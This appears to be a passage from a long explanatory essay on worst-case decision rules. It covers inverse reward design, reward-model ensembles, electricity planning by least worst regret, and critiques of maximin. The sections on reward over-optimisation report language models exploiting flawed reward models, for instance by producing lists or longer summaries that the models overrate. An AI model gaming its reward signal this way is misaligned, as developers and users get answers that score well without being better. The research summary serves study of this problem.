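A manager still has to pick ω. For this, Blesch and Eisenhauer follow Wald, who judged the whole procedure for turning data into decisions, and did so before any data arrived. Their example is an urn with an unknown share of black balls. Someone draws 50 balls, putting each one back, and guesses the share. The guess is a weighted average of the sample share and one half, and the penalty is the squared error.

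With all the weight on the sample, the average penalty is 0.005 if the true share is one half and falls to zero as the share approaches 0 or 1. The maximin weight on the sample is about 0.87, which makes the average penalty about 0.0038 whatever the true share. Someone who considers every share equally likely and minimises the expected penalty gives the sample a weight of about 0.96. Both methods therefore pull the estimate towards a central value, as the Bayesian correction does.

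For the buses, they took a grid of possible mileage distributions and drew 100 samples of 55 months from each. They worked out the replacement rule that each confidence level ω would produce from each sample, then averaged each level's performance over the samples from each distribution. No level did best under every distribution. A level of 0.36 was best by maximin, and 0.1 was best by minimax regret. A manager who considered every distribution on the grid equally likely and maximised expected utility would use the ordinary rule.

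Even maximin stops far short of full caution. With ω at 1, the manager would plan every month for the largest recorded increase, however rare. A rule that uses so little of the data can do badly even in bad conditions.

The equal weights are hard to defend for a real fleet. They imply that a bus jumps two steps in a third of months on average, but in the records this happens in about 1% of months. Maximin and minimax regret also include, without discounting, distributions that anyone familiar with buses would dismiss. The recommended values of ω therefore suit a manager who knows nothing about buses, and a manager with experience or records could reasonably choose other values.

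### Checking a decision against nearby models

Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, use the same kind of neighbourhood to test whether a decision is sensitive to the model. The analyst first fits the best model she can and finds the option with the lowest expected loss. She then calculates each option's highest expected loss among distributions within a given relative entropy of that model, and widens the neighbourhood to see whether the ranking changes. This avoids what they call the "extreme pessimism" of plain minimax, because the worst case stays close to what the data support.

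In the example from the start, option A pays 100 or −200, option B pays 40 or 30, and the estimated probability of the bad state is 0.1. A has the higher expected value until that probability reaches about 0.21, which is a relative entropy of about 0.05 from the estimate. If the estimate came from 10 observations, Blesch and Eisenhauer's formula for the size of the set, adapted to two outcomes, puts that threshold on the edge of a 68% confidence set, so the choice of A is fragile. With 100 observations, the threshold lies outside even the 99% set, and the designer can choose A without deciding how cautious to be.

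Watson and Holmes argue that the harm from a wrong model depends on the decision being made. Someone who fits a normal distribution to exponentially distributed data will still estimate the mean well from a large sample, but may be badly wrong about the probability that a value falls between two limits. Watson and Holmes therefore vary only the distribution of the quantities that enter the loss function, which also keeps the check manageable when the model has many parameters.

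Like the mixture and box sets in the previous section, a relative-entropy neighbourhood cannot include an outcome to which the model gives no probability. If no bus on record has added 20,000 miles in a month, the robust rule doesn't account for that outcome at any confidence level. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) offer a partial remedy in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. The decision-maker writes down several models she takes seriously, such as one with the present bus routes and one with longer routes, without assuming that any of them is exactly right. She then applies Hansen and Sargent's penalty method, but measures each distribution's distance from the nearest of her models instead of from a single best estimate. With relative entropy as the distance, a distribution still carries an infinite penalty if it gives probability to an outcome that none of her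 models allows, so the method covers the extra mileage from longer routes only if she includes a model that allows it.

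## Choosing when the utility function itself is uncertain

Worst-case methods also apply when people are unsure of their values. Suppose a city agency is choosing between three policies for allocating scarce housing. It scores each policy out of 10 for effectiveness (how many people still have a home a year later) and for fairness between groups. The efficient policy scores 10 for effectiveness and 2 for fairness, the balanced policy 6 and 6, and the fair policy 2 and 9. The agency's utility is w times the effectiveness score plus (1 − w) times the fairness score, but its directors agree only that w is between 0.3 and 0.8.

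| Policy | Utility at w = 0.3 | At w = 0.55 | At w = 0.8 | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Fair | 6.9 | 5.15 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5 |

The efficient policy is best at the middle weight, 0.55. It is also best on average if every weight in the range is equally likely, because each policy's average utility is its utility at the average weight. The average therefore doesn't reflect how widely the directors disagree. Maximin and minimax regret both select the balanced policy, though minimax regret only narrowly. The balanced policy is the best of the three for only a seventh of the possible weights, those between about 0.43 and 0.5, but it does reasonably well for all of them.

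### No natural zero or unit

When only the state of the world is uncertain, every outcome is measured with the same utility function, and rescaling it doesn't change how the policies rank. With several utility functions, the agency could double one of them, or add 10 to it, without changing the others. The rescaled function would still represent the same preferences, but it might no longer be the one that gives a policy its lowest utility.

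In the table above, the two weights add up to 1. The agency could instead fix the weight on effectiveness at 1, which would measure utility in units of effectiveness, or fix the weight on fairness at 1. Either change only multiplies each utility function by a positive number, so each function's ranking of the policies stays the same.

| Scaling | Maximin choice | Minimax regret choice |
|---|---|---|
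| Weights add up to 1 | Balanced | Balanced |
| Weight on effectiveness is 1 | Efficient | Balanced |
| Weight on fairness is 1 | Fair | Efficient |

Maximin can thus select any of the three policies. Fixing the weight on effectiveness at 1 scales up the utility functions that favour fairness. Every policy's lowest utility then comes from the function that gives effectiveness the most weight relative to fairness, so maximin selects the efficient policy. Fixing the weight on fairness has the opposite effect.

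The choice of zero matters too, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Inverse Reward Design*. If the agency gives its current policy a utility of zero under every function, maximin will keep that policy unless another is better under all of them. In this example, the agency would keep whichever policy it started with. That may be reasonable if the directors want unanimity before they change anything, but it would be a mistake to adopt this rule by accident. Minimax regret avoids the problem because subtracting one utility from another cancels out the zero, but it still depends on the units.

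A common remedy is to rescale each utility function so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Maximin and minimax regret then always agree, since an option's regret is 1 minus its utility, and here both select the balanced policy. But the result depends on which options are available. If a fourth policy is added that scores 5 and 0, which is worse than the balanced policy under both functions, the choice switches to the efficient policy.

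Maximising expected utility only partly avoids this problem. Changing the zeros of the utility functions doesn't affect which option has the highest average, but changing their units can, as Millner's planner found when adding up different people's utilities. In the housing example, averaging over evenly spread values of w happens to favour the efficient policy under all three scalings.

### Asking questions before deciding

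The agency can narrow the range of weights by asking its directors to compare policies, which most people find easier than stating a weight. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that starts from a set of possible weights and asks the user to choose between two options at a time. Each answer rules out some weights. For example, if the directors prefer the efficient policy to the fair one, then 2 + 8w is at least 9 − 7w, so w is at least 0.47.

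People sometimes give inconsistent answers, so the method allows for errors but caps their total size. An error of 0.5 in the directors' answer would lower the limit on w from 0.47 to 0.43. After the last question, the method recommends the option with the highest worst-case utility or the smallest worst-case regret across all the remaining weights.

Shi and Knox ask reward designers questions chosen to rule out as many weights as possible. Vayanos and colleagues instead choose the questions that most improve the final recommendation, assuming the answers will be the least helpful ones possible. Under minimax regret, the best single question for the agency to ask its directors is whether they prefer the efficient policy or the fair one. The agency can then adopt the policy they prefer, which reduces its largest regret from 2.4 to 0.27.

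The same question is useless under maximin, which recommends the balanced policy whatever the directors answer. That policy already guarantees a utility of 6, and no policy has a utility above 6 if w is between 0.43 and 0.5. Vayanos and colleagues prove that no set of questions can raise the guaranteed utility when options can be blended in any proportion, though their proof doesn't extend to regret.

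With a limited list of options, asking the user questions can help under either rule. In tests on randomly generated options, Vayanos and colleagues scored the guaranteed utility from 0, for a recommendation made without any questions, to 1, for one made with full knowledge of the user's utility function. Ten well-chosen questions, fixed in advance, scored 0.78, compared with 0.56 for random questions. When the method could choose each question based on earlier answers, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.54 for random questions and 0.50 for the best of four earlier methods.

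The new method's lead is unsurprising, because it was designed to maximise this guarantee. But after ten questions, the option it recommended ranked 4.3 on average by the simulated users' real preferences, which was worse than the 4.0 averaged by one of the earlier methods.

Vayanos and colleagues also applied the method to housing in Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and 22,769 housing units had become available in a year. They used the records of 22,165 homeless adults in 16 local service networks to estimate how 25 possible allocation policies would perform. Each policy was a short decision tree that assigned people to long-term supported housing, short-term rental help or services alone. They described each policy by 17 attributes: the expected number of people still housed after a year, two measures of how easy the policy was to understand, and 14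 measures of fairness by race, age and gender.

The test used minimax regret because it is usually less conservative. After seven questions, the method always found the user's favourite policy if the answers were consistent, and one of the top six if they were not. A single well-chosen question also gave a lower worst-case regret than ten random ones usually did. But the 50 users were simulated, and their preferences had the linear form that the method assumes. Real policy-makers' preferences over 17 attributes may not have this form, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for them.

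### A written reward function as evidence

A reward function also provides evidence about its designer's values. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt over grass and forgets about lava. If the robot comes across lava and follows her function literally, it may drive into it.

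Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that a designer chooses a reward function that works well in the environment she has in mind. More precisely, the probability that she writes a particular function is proportional to

exp(β × the average true reward of the behaviour it produces in that environment),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward function. In a world without lava, a function that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so Alice's choice is no evidence either way. The robot can be fairly sure that she dislikes grass, but it should be very unsure how she feels about lava.

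Suppose a route across lava takes 4 steps and a detour takes 8, each step has a reward of −1, and the true reward for crossing the lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The expected total is −4 for the direct route and −8 for the detour, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. In the worst case the direct route totals −14 and the detour still totals −8, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of possible reward functions and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

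They needed a common zero for these functions, and tried three. The most successful assigned zero utility to the average behaviour that Alice's function produced in the original environment, so a robot in doubt tries to behave as it did there. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than over the whole route. With a single worst case for the whole route, one sampled function has to give low utility to every dangerous kind of terrain, and a small sample may not include such a function.

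In simple grid worlds, the robot reliably avoided lava. When two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, because one registered lava as the target, the robot headed for a place that both registered as the target. The method still helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, but it did worse when a classifier first sorted each reading into dirt, grass or target. Alice's function then produced behaviour based on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw readings. This made it harder to infer a linear reward function that matched the behaviour, and to infer how uncertain the robot should be about it.

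The main drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions. The method also assumes that designers don't make systematic mistakes, and that the set of possible reward functions includes something close to the true one. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on this approach and describes similar choices between taking the worst case for each state and taking it for the whole route. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown, and limits its scale by assuming it lies between −1 and 1.

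### Over-optimising a learned reward

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models often learn a reward function from people's choices. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person will prefer. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). The developers can then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. A simpler method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

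The reward model is only an approximation, so pushing its score too high can make the answers worse, as Goodhart's law suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

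The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the relative entropy between the optimised language model and the original, a measure of how far optimisation has moved it. For best-of-n, the relative entropy is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the change in the gold score is close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks when d is α/2β, and the whole gain has gone when d is twice that. If the best answers come from choosing among 10, for example, choosing among about 740 is no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues found this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d).

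Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall. They make the gold score rise less than the reward model predicts, which is the optimiser's curse, but if the errors are normally distributed, the score still rises. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

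Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The gold-score measurements cannot detect cases where people choose an answer they don't really want.

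### Using the lowest of several scores

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried a worst-case remedy. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and gave each answer the lowest of its five scores. An answer then scores too high only if all five models overrate it. They also tried the average score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. As in the earlier experiments, a larger reward model replaced human judges, but in some tests they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement.

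With best-of-n, taking the lowest score eliminated over-optimisation for n up to 12,500, but averaging the scores did not when the labels were noisy. All three methods beat a typical single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score only reduced over-optimisation. Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

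Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Using the lowest score worked slightly better than using the average with small reward models on one summarisation task, but worse than the other methods overall. Whether the reward models were pretrained separately mattered more than how their scores were combined. The resulting summaries beat the original language model's 90% of the time with five separately pretrained reward models, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a typical single model.

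Eisenstein and colleagues also faced the scaling problem. The formula for predicting preferences uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a given question doesn't change its predictions. Suppose one model scores two answers 1 and 2, and another scores them 15 and 12. The answers' lowest scores are 1 and 2, so the second answer wins and the second model has no influence. If each model's scores are centred on zero, they become −0.5 and 0.5 for the first model, and 1.5 and −1.5 for the second. The answers' lowest scores are now −0.5 and −1.5, so the first answer wins. They therefore trained their models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

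Worst-case analysis gives no protection when every utility function in the set has the same error, and even the separately pretrained models shared some errors. In one set of human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After reinforcement learning with the average of five reward models, about half of the language model's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five models gave these changes high scores, so the lowest score would have been high too.

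### Results in 2025 and 2026

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a result that fits this pattern. If the reward models' errors are independent and average to zero, a language model optimised for their average score approaches the performance of one optimised for the true reward as the number of reward models, n, grows. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, the language model instead approaches the best behaviour for the biased reward, and adding more reward models does not remove the bias.

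The theorem covers the average score but not the lowest. The lowest of five independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.16 standard deviations below zero, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below. Adding models therefore makes the lowest score more pessimistic, not more accurate. Using the lowest score in effect penalises answers on which the models disagree. An error shared by all the models raises their scores without changing how much they disagree, so it doesn't increase the penalty.

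Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show why the damage can grow so quickly. In standard reinforcement learning for language models, a number λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(score/λ). If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, its odds relative to a correctly scored answer are too high by a factor of about 2.7 when λ is 1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. They suggest asking people how strongly they prefer one answer to another, because comparisons alone don't limit how large the scoring errors can be.

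Collecting more comparisons also helps. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a formula for how the effect of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models based on networks of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

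Much other work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), the reward models share one network and differ only in their final layers. This worked as well as a full ensemble in initial experiments. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other variants, including one that averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model. These methods save computation, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that models with more in common will share more errors.

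*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers an answer's score according to how unusual the answer is for the language model. This doesn't rely on disagreement between reward models, so it could catch an error that they all share, provided the exploit produces unusual answers. But an excellent answer may be unusual too, and the penalty could then rule it out, just as Alice's robot would avoid the pot of gold.

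## Electricity planning by least worst regret, and the objections to worst-case rules

Unlike the housing agency, which could question its directors before it chose a policy, electricity planners cannot ask anyone which forecast of demand will come true. They must order power stations and transmission lines years before they find out. In Britain they have often decided by minimax regret, which they call least worst regret. They apply it to a handful of scenarios and do not have to say how likely each one is.

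Planners use regret instead of cost because some costs are the same whichever plan they choose. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of a future in which Britain heats its homes with hydrogen. If the hydrogen network makes this the most expensive scenario under every plan, minimax cost selects the plan that is cheapest in that scenario, even if the saving is small and another plan is much cheaper in other scenarios. Regret subtracts the cost of the best plan in each scenario, which removes the shared expense. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax cost and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost gives 0.325, the lowest possible average in this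 test and only slightly below the result for minimax regret.

### How much generating capacity to buy

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system, advises the government each year on how much generating capacity to secure through auctions. In 2015 its predecessor did this for the winter of 2019–20. The cost of securing x megawatts in a given scenario was

£17,000 × (expected megawatt-hours of unmet demand) + £49,000 × x.

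The £17,000 is the value of a megawatt-hour to customers who would otherwise go without it, and the £49,000 is the price of a megawatt of new capacity. On these figures an extra megawatt pays for itself if customers would need it for more than about 2.9 hours over the winter.

The planners had five main scenarios and 14 variations, such as a harsher winter. Least worst regret gave a figure of 47.8 gigawatts (GW). Anderson and Zachary found that this figure depended only on the two most extreme variations, one in each direction. Deleting the other 17 scenarios, including all five main ones, would not have changed it. More generally, if a plan consists of n quantities that can vary continuously, and the regrets satisfy a mild condition on their shape, then at most n + 1 scenarios determine the choice.

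Suppose unmet demand halves with each extra gigawatt, and the ideal capacity is 40 GW in the lowest scenario and 46 GW in the highest. The least-worst-regret choice is then 43.9 GW, which is above the midpoint because a large shortage costs more than an equally large surplus. Adding scenarios between these two does not change the choice. But raising the ideal capacity in the highest scenario to 47 GW raises the choice to 44.7 GW, which costs about £39 million more.

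NESO still uses least worst regret for these auctions, with an adjustment. For 2027/28 it recommended buying 5.0 GW in the auction held a year ahead, 0.4 GW more than the least worst regret result, according to the *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), which independent advisers wrote for the energy department (DESNZ). NESO now describes many uncertainties with probability distributions, so fewer scenarios remain in the regret calculation. It added the 0.4 GW to keep to the level of caution that ministers had accepted in earlier years. Some of that caution had evidently come from the list of scenarios rather than from an explicit decision about risk. The panel wants NESO to clarify how it will move to a fully probabilistic method and to consider a more formal way of setting such additions.

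### Which power lines to build

The operator also used least worst regret to decide each year which improvements to the transmission network to start. In September 2016 the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked it to re-examine the method, because a single scenario, Gone Green, might justify building lines too early or building lines that would be little used. In reply, NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review* defends the rule mainly by criticising the alternative, assigning probabilities to the scenarios, as subjective and easy to manipulate. A gas shipper would probably give a low-carbon future a lower probability than an offshore wind developer would, even if both were honest, and changing one probability could reverse a recommendation.

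The review concedes that the two most extreme scenarios decide the result, and that the more congested of the two can dominate. This is because building an unnecessary line wastes at most its price, whereas the cost of managing without a necessary one keeps growing with congestion. The reliance on extreme scenarios weakens the argument about manipulation, since an interested party can exaggerate a scenario as easily as a probability. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

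Another common defence is that the rule treats all scenarios alike. NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) even describes least worst regret as assuming that every scenario is equally likely. This is a mistake, because the rule can select a plan that no probabilities, equal or otherwise, would justify. Suppose one plan costs 4 in both of two scenarios, a second costs 0 and 5, and a third costs 5 and 0. The largest regrets are 4, 5 and 5, so least worst regret selects the first plan. Yet whatever the probabilities, either the second or the third plan has an expected cost of 2.5 or less. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three scenarios.

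### An option that nobody would choose

The 2016 review illustrates the rule with the net benefits of four strategies in four scenarios.

| Strategy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 27 | 30 | 13 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 | 32 | 25 | 18 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 17 |

Strategy 3 wins, but it would only tie with strategy 2 if planners deleted strategies 1 and 4, which are both far behind. The best result in scenario 4 would then fall from 20 to 18, and strategy 2's largest regret would fall to 5, the same as strategy 3's.

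In a smaller example, adding a third option changes the winner. Option A yields 10 in one state and 2 in another, and option B yields 6 and 5. A's largest regret is 3 and B's is 4, so minimax regret selects A. Adding option C, which yields 0 and 9, raises A's largest regret to 7. B's stays at 4 and C's is 10, so the rule now selects B.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
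|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 9 | – | 10 |

C has the largest regret of the three, so the rule does not select it. But adding C raises the best payoff in state 2 from 5 to 9, which adds 4 to A's regret there, so the rule now selects B instead of A. Economists say such a rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

NESO replies that an option which is best in some scenario is relevant to anyone who cares about regret. This is fair if the planner expects an inquiry to compare her decision with everything she could have done. It is a weak defence if she is choosing on behalf of electricity customers, because C doesn't change what A or B would give them. A supplier that wants to build B could also exploit the rule by proposing C without intending to build it. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable decoy can make any option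 win, provided that option is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario.

Minimax regret can also produce circular preferences. For example, if three plans cost (0, 1, 3), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) in three scenarios, a planner who compares them two at a time will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

The decision on a project can also depend on which other projects it is grouped with, even when their costs are unrelated. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, building a project costs 3 in one scenario, and doing without it costs 4 in the other. A planner considering this project alone builds it, because the largest regret is 3 if she does and 4 if she doesn't. If she considers two identical projects together, the largest regret is 8 for building neither, 6 for building both and 4 for building one, so she builds only one. Minimising expected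 cost would give the same decision on each project either way. This is a problem for a network planner who sometimes assesses the country region by region, as NESO's 2025 method allows, because moving a boundary could change which lines get built.

### Anderson and Zachary's remedies

One remedy is to compare each option with the median result in a scenario instead of the best. This reduces the influence of a decoy with a very good result in one scenario, but the decoy can still change the winner. With only A and B, the medians in the two scenarios are 8 and 3.5, and A's largest shortfall is 1.5 compared with B's 2. With C included, the medians are 6 and 5, A's largest shortfall is 3 and B's is 0, so the choice again switches from A to B. Anderson and Zachary prove that a rule based on ordinary regrets can avoid the problem completely only if it amounts to minimising expected cost under some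 set of probabilities.

To limit the influence of extreme scenarios, they require each one to be no more likely than a related core scenario, so its probability can be at most one half. The planner then minimises the highest expected regret over all probabilities that meet this condition. In the capacity example, suppose the core scenarios have ideal capacities of 42 and 44 GW, each paired with the nearer extreme. Revising the top scenario from 46 to 47 GW now raises the recommendation by 0.72 GW instead of 0.79. The improvement is small because the cost of a shortage rises so steeply that the extreme scenario still dominates when it shares its weight equally with its core scenario.

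### The new method for network planning

NESO has tried several ways of reducing its dependence on extreme scenarios. The 2016 review included commitments to set up a committee to examine doubtful recommendations, and to calculate how likely a scenario would have to be to justify each investment. From 2021 the operator also used weighted regret in marginal cases. It multiplied each scenario's regrets by a weight, then repeated the calculation with many sets of weights to see whether the winning option changed.

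*CSNP* (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), a study for NESO co-written by Zachary, recommended replacing least worst regret with robust Bayesian analysis. The planner calculates each plan's expected cost under many sets of probabilities and looks for a plan that is always best or nearly best. In the study's test, five possible reinforcements gave 32 combinations. Least worst regret selected all five, and this plan also had the lowest expected cost for 99.4% of the sets of probabilities. Raising its cost in one scenario by £10 million, or 0.04%, made least worst regret switch to a plan with four reinforcements, which was best for 57% of the sets.

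The example is less damaging to least worst regret than it looks. The total cost was about £25 billion, and where the four-part plan was not the best, it was at most about £5 million worse, so either plan would have been fine. The plan the Bayesian method ranked first changed too, but that method had the advantage of showing the planner that the plans were nearly tied. The 57% treats every set of probabilities as equally plausible, so it is not the probability that the plan is best.

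NESO now plans the network differently. Under its *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026), planners design the network for one chosen pathway of future supply and demand. They filter the designs by economic value, shortlist them on environmental, community and practical grounds, and use cost-benefit analysis to help select one. They can then test the selected design against other pathways, different weather and combinations of failures. Ofgem has conditionally approved the method (*Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology*), and the first plan is due by the end of 2028 (NESO's *Beyond 2030 Update*).

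The 2016 review had rejected planning for a single forecast because it would make the future seem more certain than it was. The new pathway is more than a forecast, because it is a government-backed plan that ministers can help bring about. But a design that is best for one pathway may be fragile in the same way as the optimal solution of a linear program. Testing the design afterwards may reveal the weakness, but the planners will have a sturdier alternative only if one survived the earlier stages.

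### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

Plain maximin is immune to decoys. It selects B over A whether or not C is available, because B's worst payoff is 5 and A's is 2. The best-known objection to it concerns its disregard for probabilities, and comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in his 1975 paper *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*

Harsanyi imagines someone in New York who must choose between a dull, badly paid job in the city and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, which she would have to fly to at once. He assumes for simplicity that a plane crash is the only way she could die in the near future. The worst outcome of going to Chicago is death, which is worse than a dull job, so under maximin she should stay, however safe the flight. An expected-utility maximiser would weigh the risk against the benefit. If she would accept a risk of death of up to 1 in 10,000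 to get the better job, she should take a flight with a risk of 1 in a million.

The rule still fails without the simplifying assumption. If she could also die in a traffic accident in New York, both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally.

Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would hold in it. He argued that they would judge each arrangement by its worst position. Harsanyi thought they should consider themselves equally likely to be anyone and maximise expected utility, which favours the society with the highest average utility.

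Rawls agreed that maximin is unsuitable for most decisions, but thought it reasonable when three conditions hold. The chooser must have good reason to discount any estimates of the probabilities, she must care little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes that she could hardly accept. Harsanyi's flight example does not meet the first two, since airlines have accident records and the better job matters to the chooser. It therefore refutes maximin as a general rule, but not Rawls's more limited use of it.

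Generating capacity doesn't meet all three conditions either. Planners may have little basis for assigning probabilities to future government policy, but customers care about their bills well beyond any guaranteed minimum. And a planner who values unmet demand at £17,000 a megawatt-hour has already accepted some risk of shortage when preventing it would cost too much.

### Minimax cost as extreme risk aversion

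People sometimes choose a worst-case rule because they don't want to specify a utility function. Anderson and Zachary point out that minimax cost is the limit of expected utility as risk aversion becomes extreme. Under exponential utility, the sure payoff a person considers as good as an option has the same formula as Hansen and Sargent's penalised worst case, with her risk aversion, k, in place of 1/ξ. If the worst payoff has probability p, this sure payoff is never below the worst payoff and at most log(1/p)/k above it. As k grows, that gap shrinks to zero for any p above zero, so in the limit only the worst payoff, or the largest cost, matters.

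The table applies the formula to the designer's original two options. A yields 100 or −200, B yields 40 or 30, and the bad state has probability 0.1.

| k | Sure payoff equivalent to A | Sure payoff equivalent to B |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 70 | 39 |
| 0.01 | −7 | 39 |
| 0.1 | −177 | 38 |
| 1 | −198 | 32 |
| Limit as k grows | −200 | 30 |

With k at 1, A would still be as bad as a sure loss of 186 if the bad state had a probability of one in a million. Someone with this utility function would also refuse any 50–50 bet that could lose her more than 0.69, whatever the prize. This is a stronger form of Rabin's absurd refusal, and it gets worse as k rises. In the limit, no prize is large enough to compensate for even a tiny worsening of the worst case. Somebody who adopts minimax cost without having this attitude has chosen the wrong utility function, just like a designer who uses payoffs as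 utilities when they aren't.

### Guarantees when there is no good prior

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defended worst-case methods in the 2012 essay *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*. He describes Bayesian methods as aiming for good performance on average, under a prior probability distribution, and frequentist methods as aiming for it in the worst case. He recommends frequentist methods when no good prior is available or the user needs guaranteed performance, and Bayesian methods otherwise.

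Online learning shows how useful a guarantee can be. Suppose a program must make a series of yes-or-no predictions with the help of N forecasters. It gives each forecaster a weight, which it reduces by a fixed factor whenever that forecaster is wrong, and follows one of them at random with probability proportional to the weights. Over T predictions, with a suitable factor, its expected number of mistakes exceeds the best forecaster's by at most

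√(T log N / 2).

With 10 forecasters and 1,000 predictions, the bound is 34 mistakes. It requires no assumptions about how the events arise, and holds even if an opponent chooses them to make the program fail.

Critics of Steinhardt's position answer that some possible world is always hopeless. If the set includes a world in which every option fails completely, all the options have the same worst case and the rule can't be used to choose between them. The user must leave such worlds out, and deciding which worlds are too implausible to include is close to choosing a prior. The online-learning guarantee avoids this problem because it concerns regret. In a hopeless world the best forecaster does badly too, so the program's regret can still be small. But the program's predictions can then be bad as well, because the guarantee only ensures that they are not much worse than the best forecaster's.

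The critics also argue that someone who needs a guarantee can write it into the utility function. If a supplier will lose a contract unless output reaches 50, she can assign a utility of 1 to any output of at least 50 and 0 to anything less. Maximising expected utility then means maximising the probability of keeping the contract. This answers Steinhardt's point about guarantees but not the one about priors, because the supplier still needs the probabilities.

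Nate Soares, who researches the theory of rational agents, rejected maxmin expected utility in a 2014 essay on the online forum LessWrong. The rule seems to offer a compromise because it allows a set of prior distributions, but in his view it amounts to caring only about the least favourable distribution in the set. Someone who is unsure of the odds still cares what happens if one of the other distributions is right, so her uncertainty gives her no reason to ignore them.

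Two bets on Ellsberg's second urn show how this can make someone miss a certain profit. Suppose a person thinks the chance of drawing black is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. One ticket pays $1 if the ball is black and another pays $1 if it is red. Under maxmin expected utility, each ticket is worth 30 cents to her, so she refuses either one alone at 40 cents. The two together cost 80 cents and always pay $1, so she will buy both if she considers them as a pair. But if a seller offers them one at a time and she doesn't know the second is coming, she will refuse each one and miss the 20 cents.

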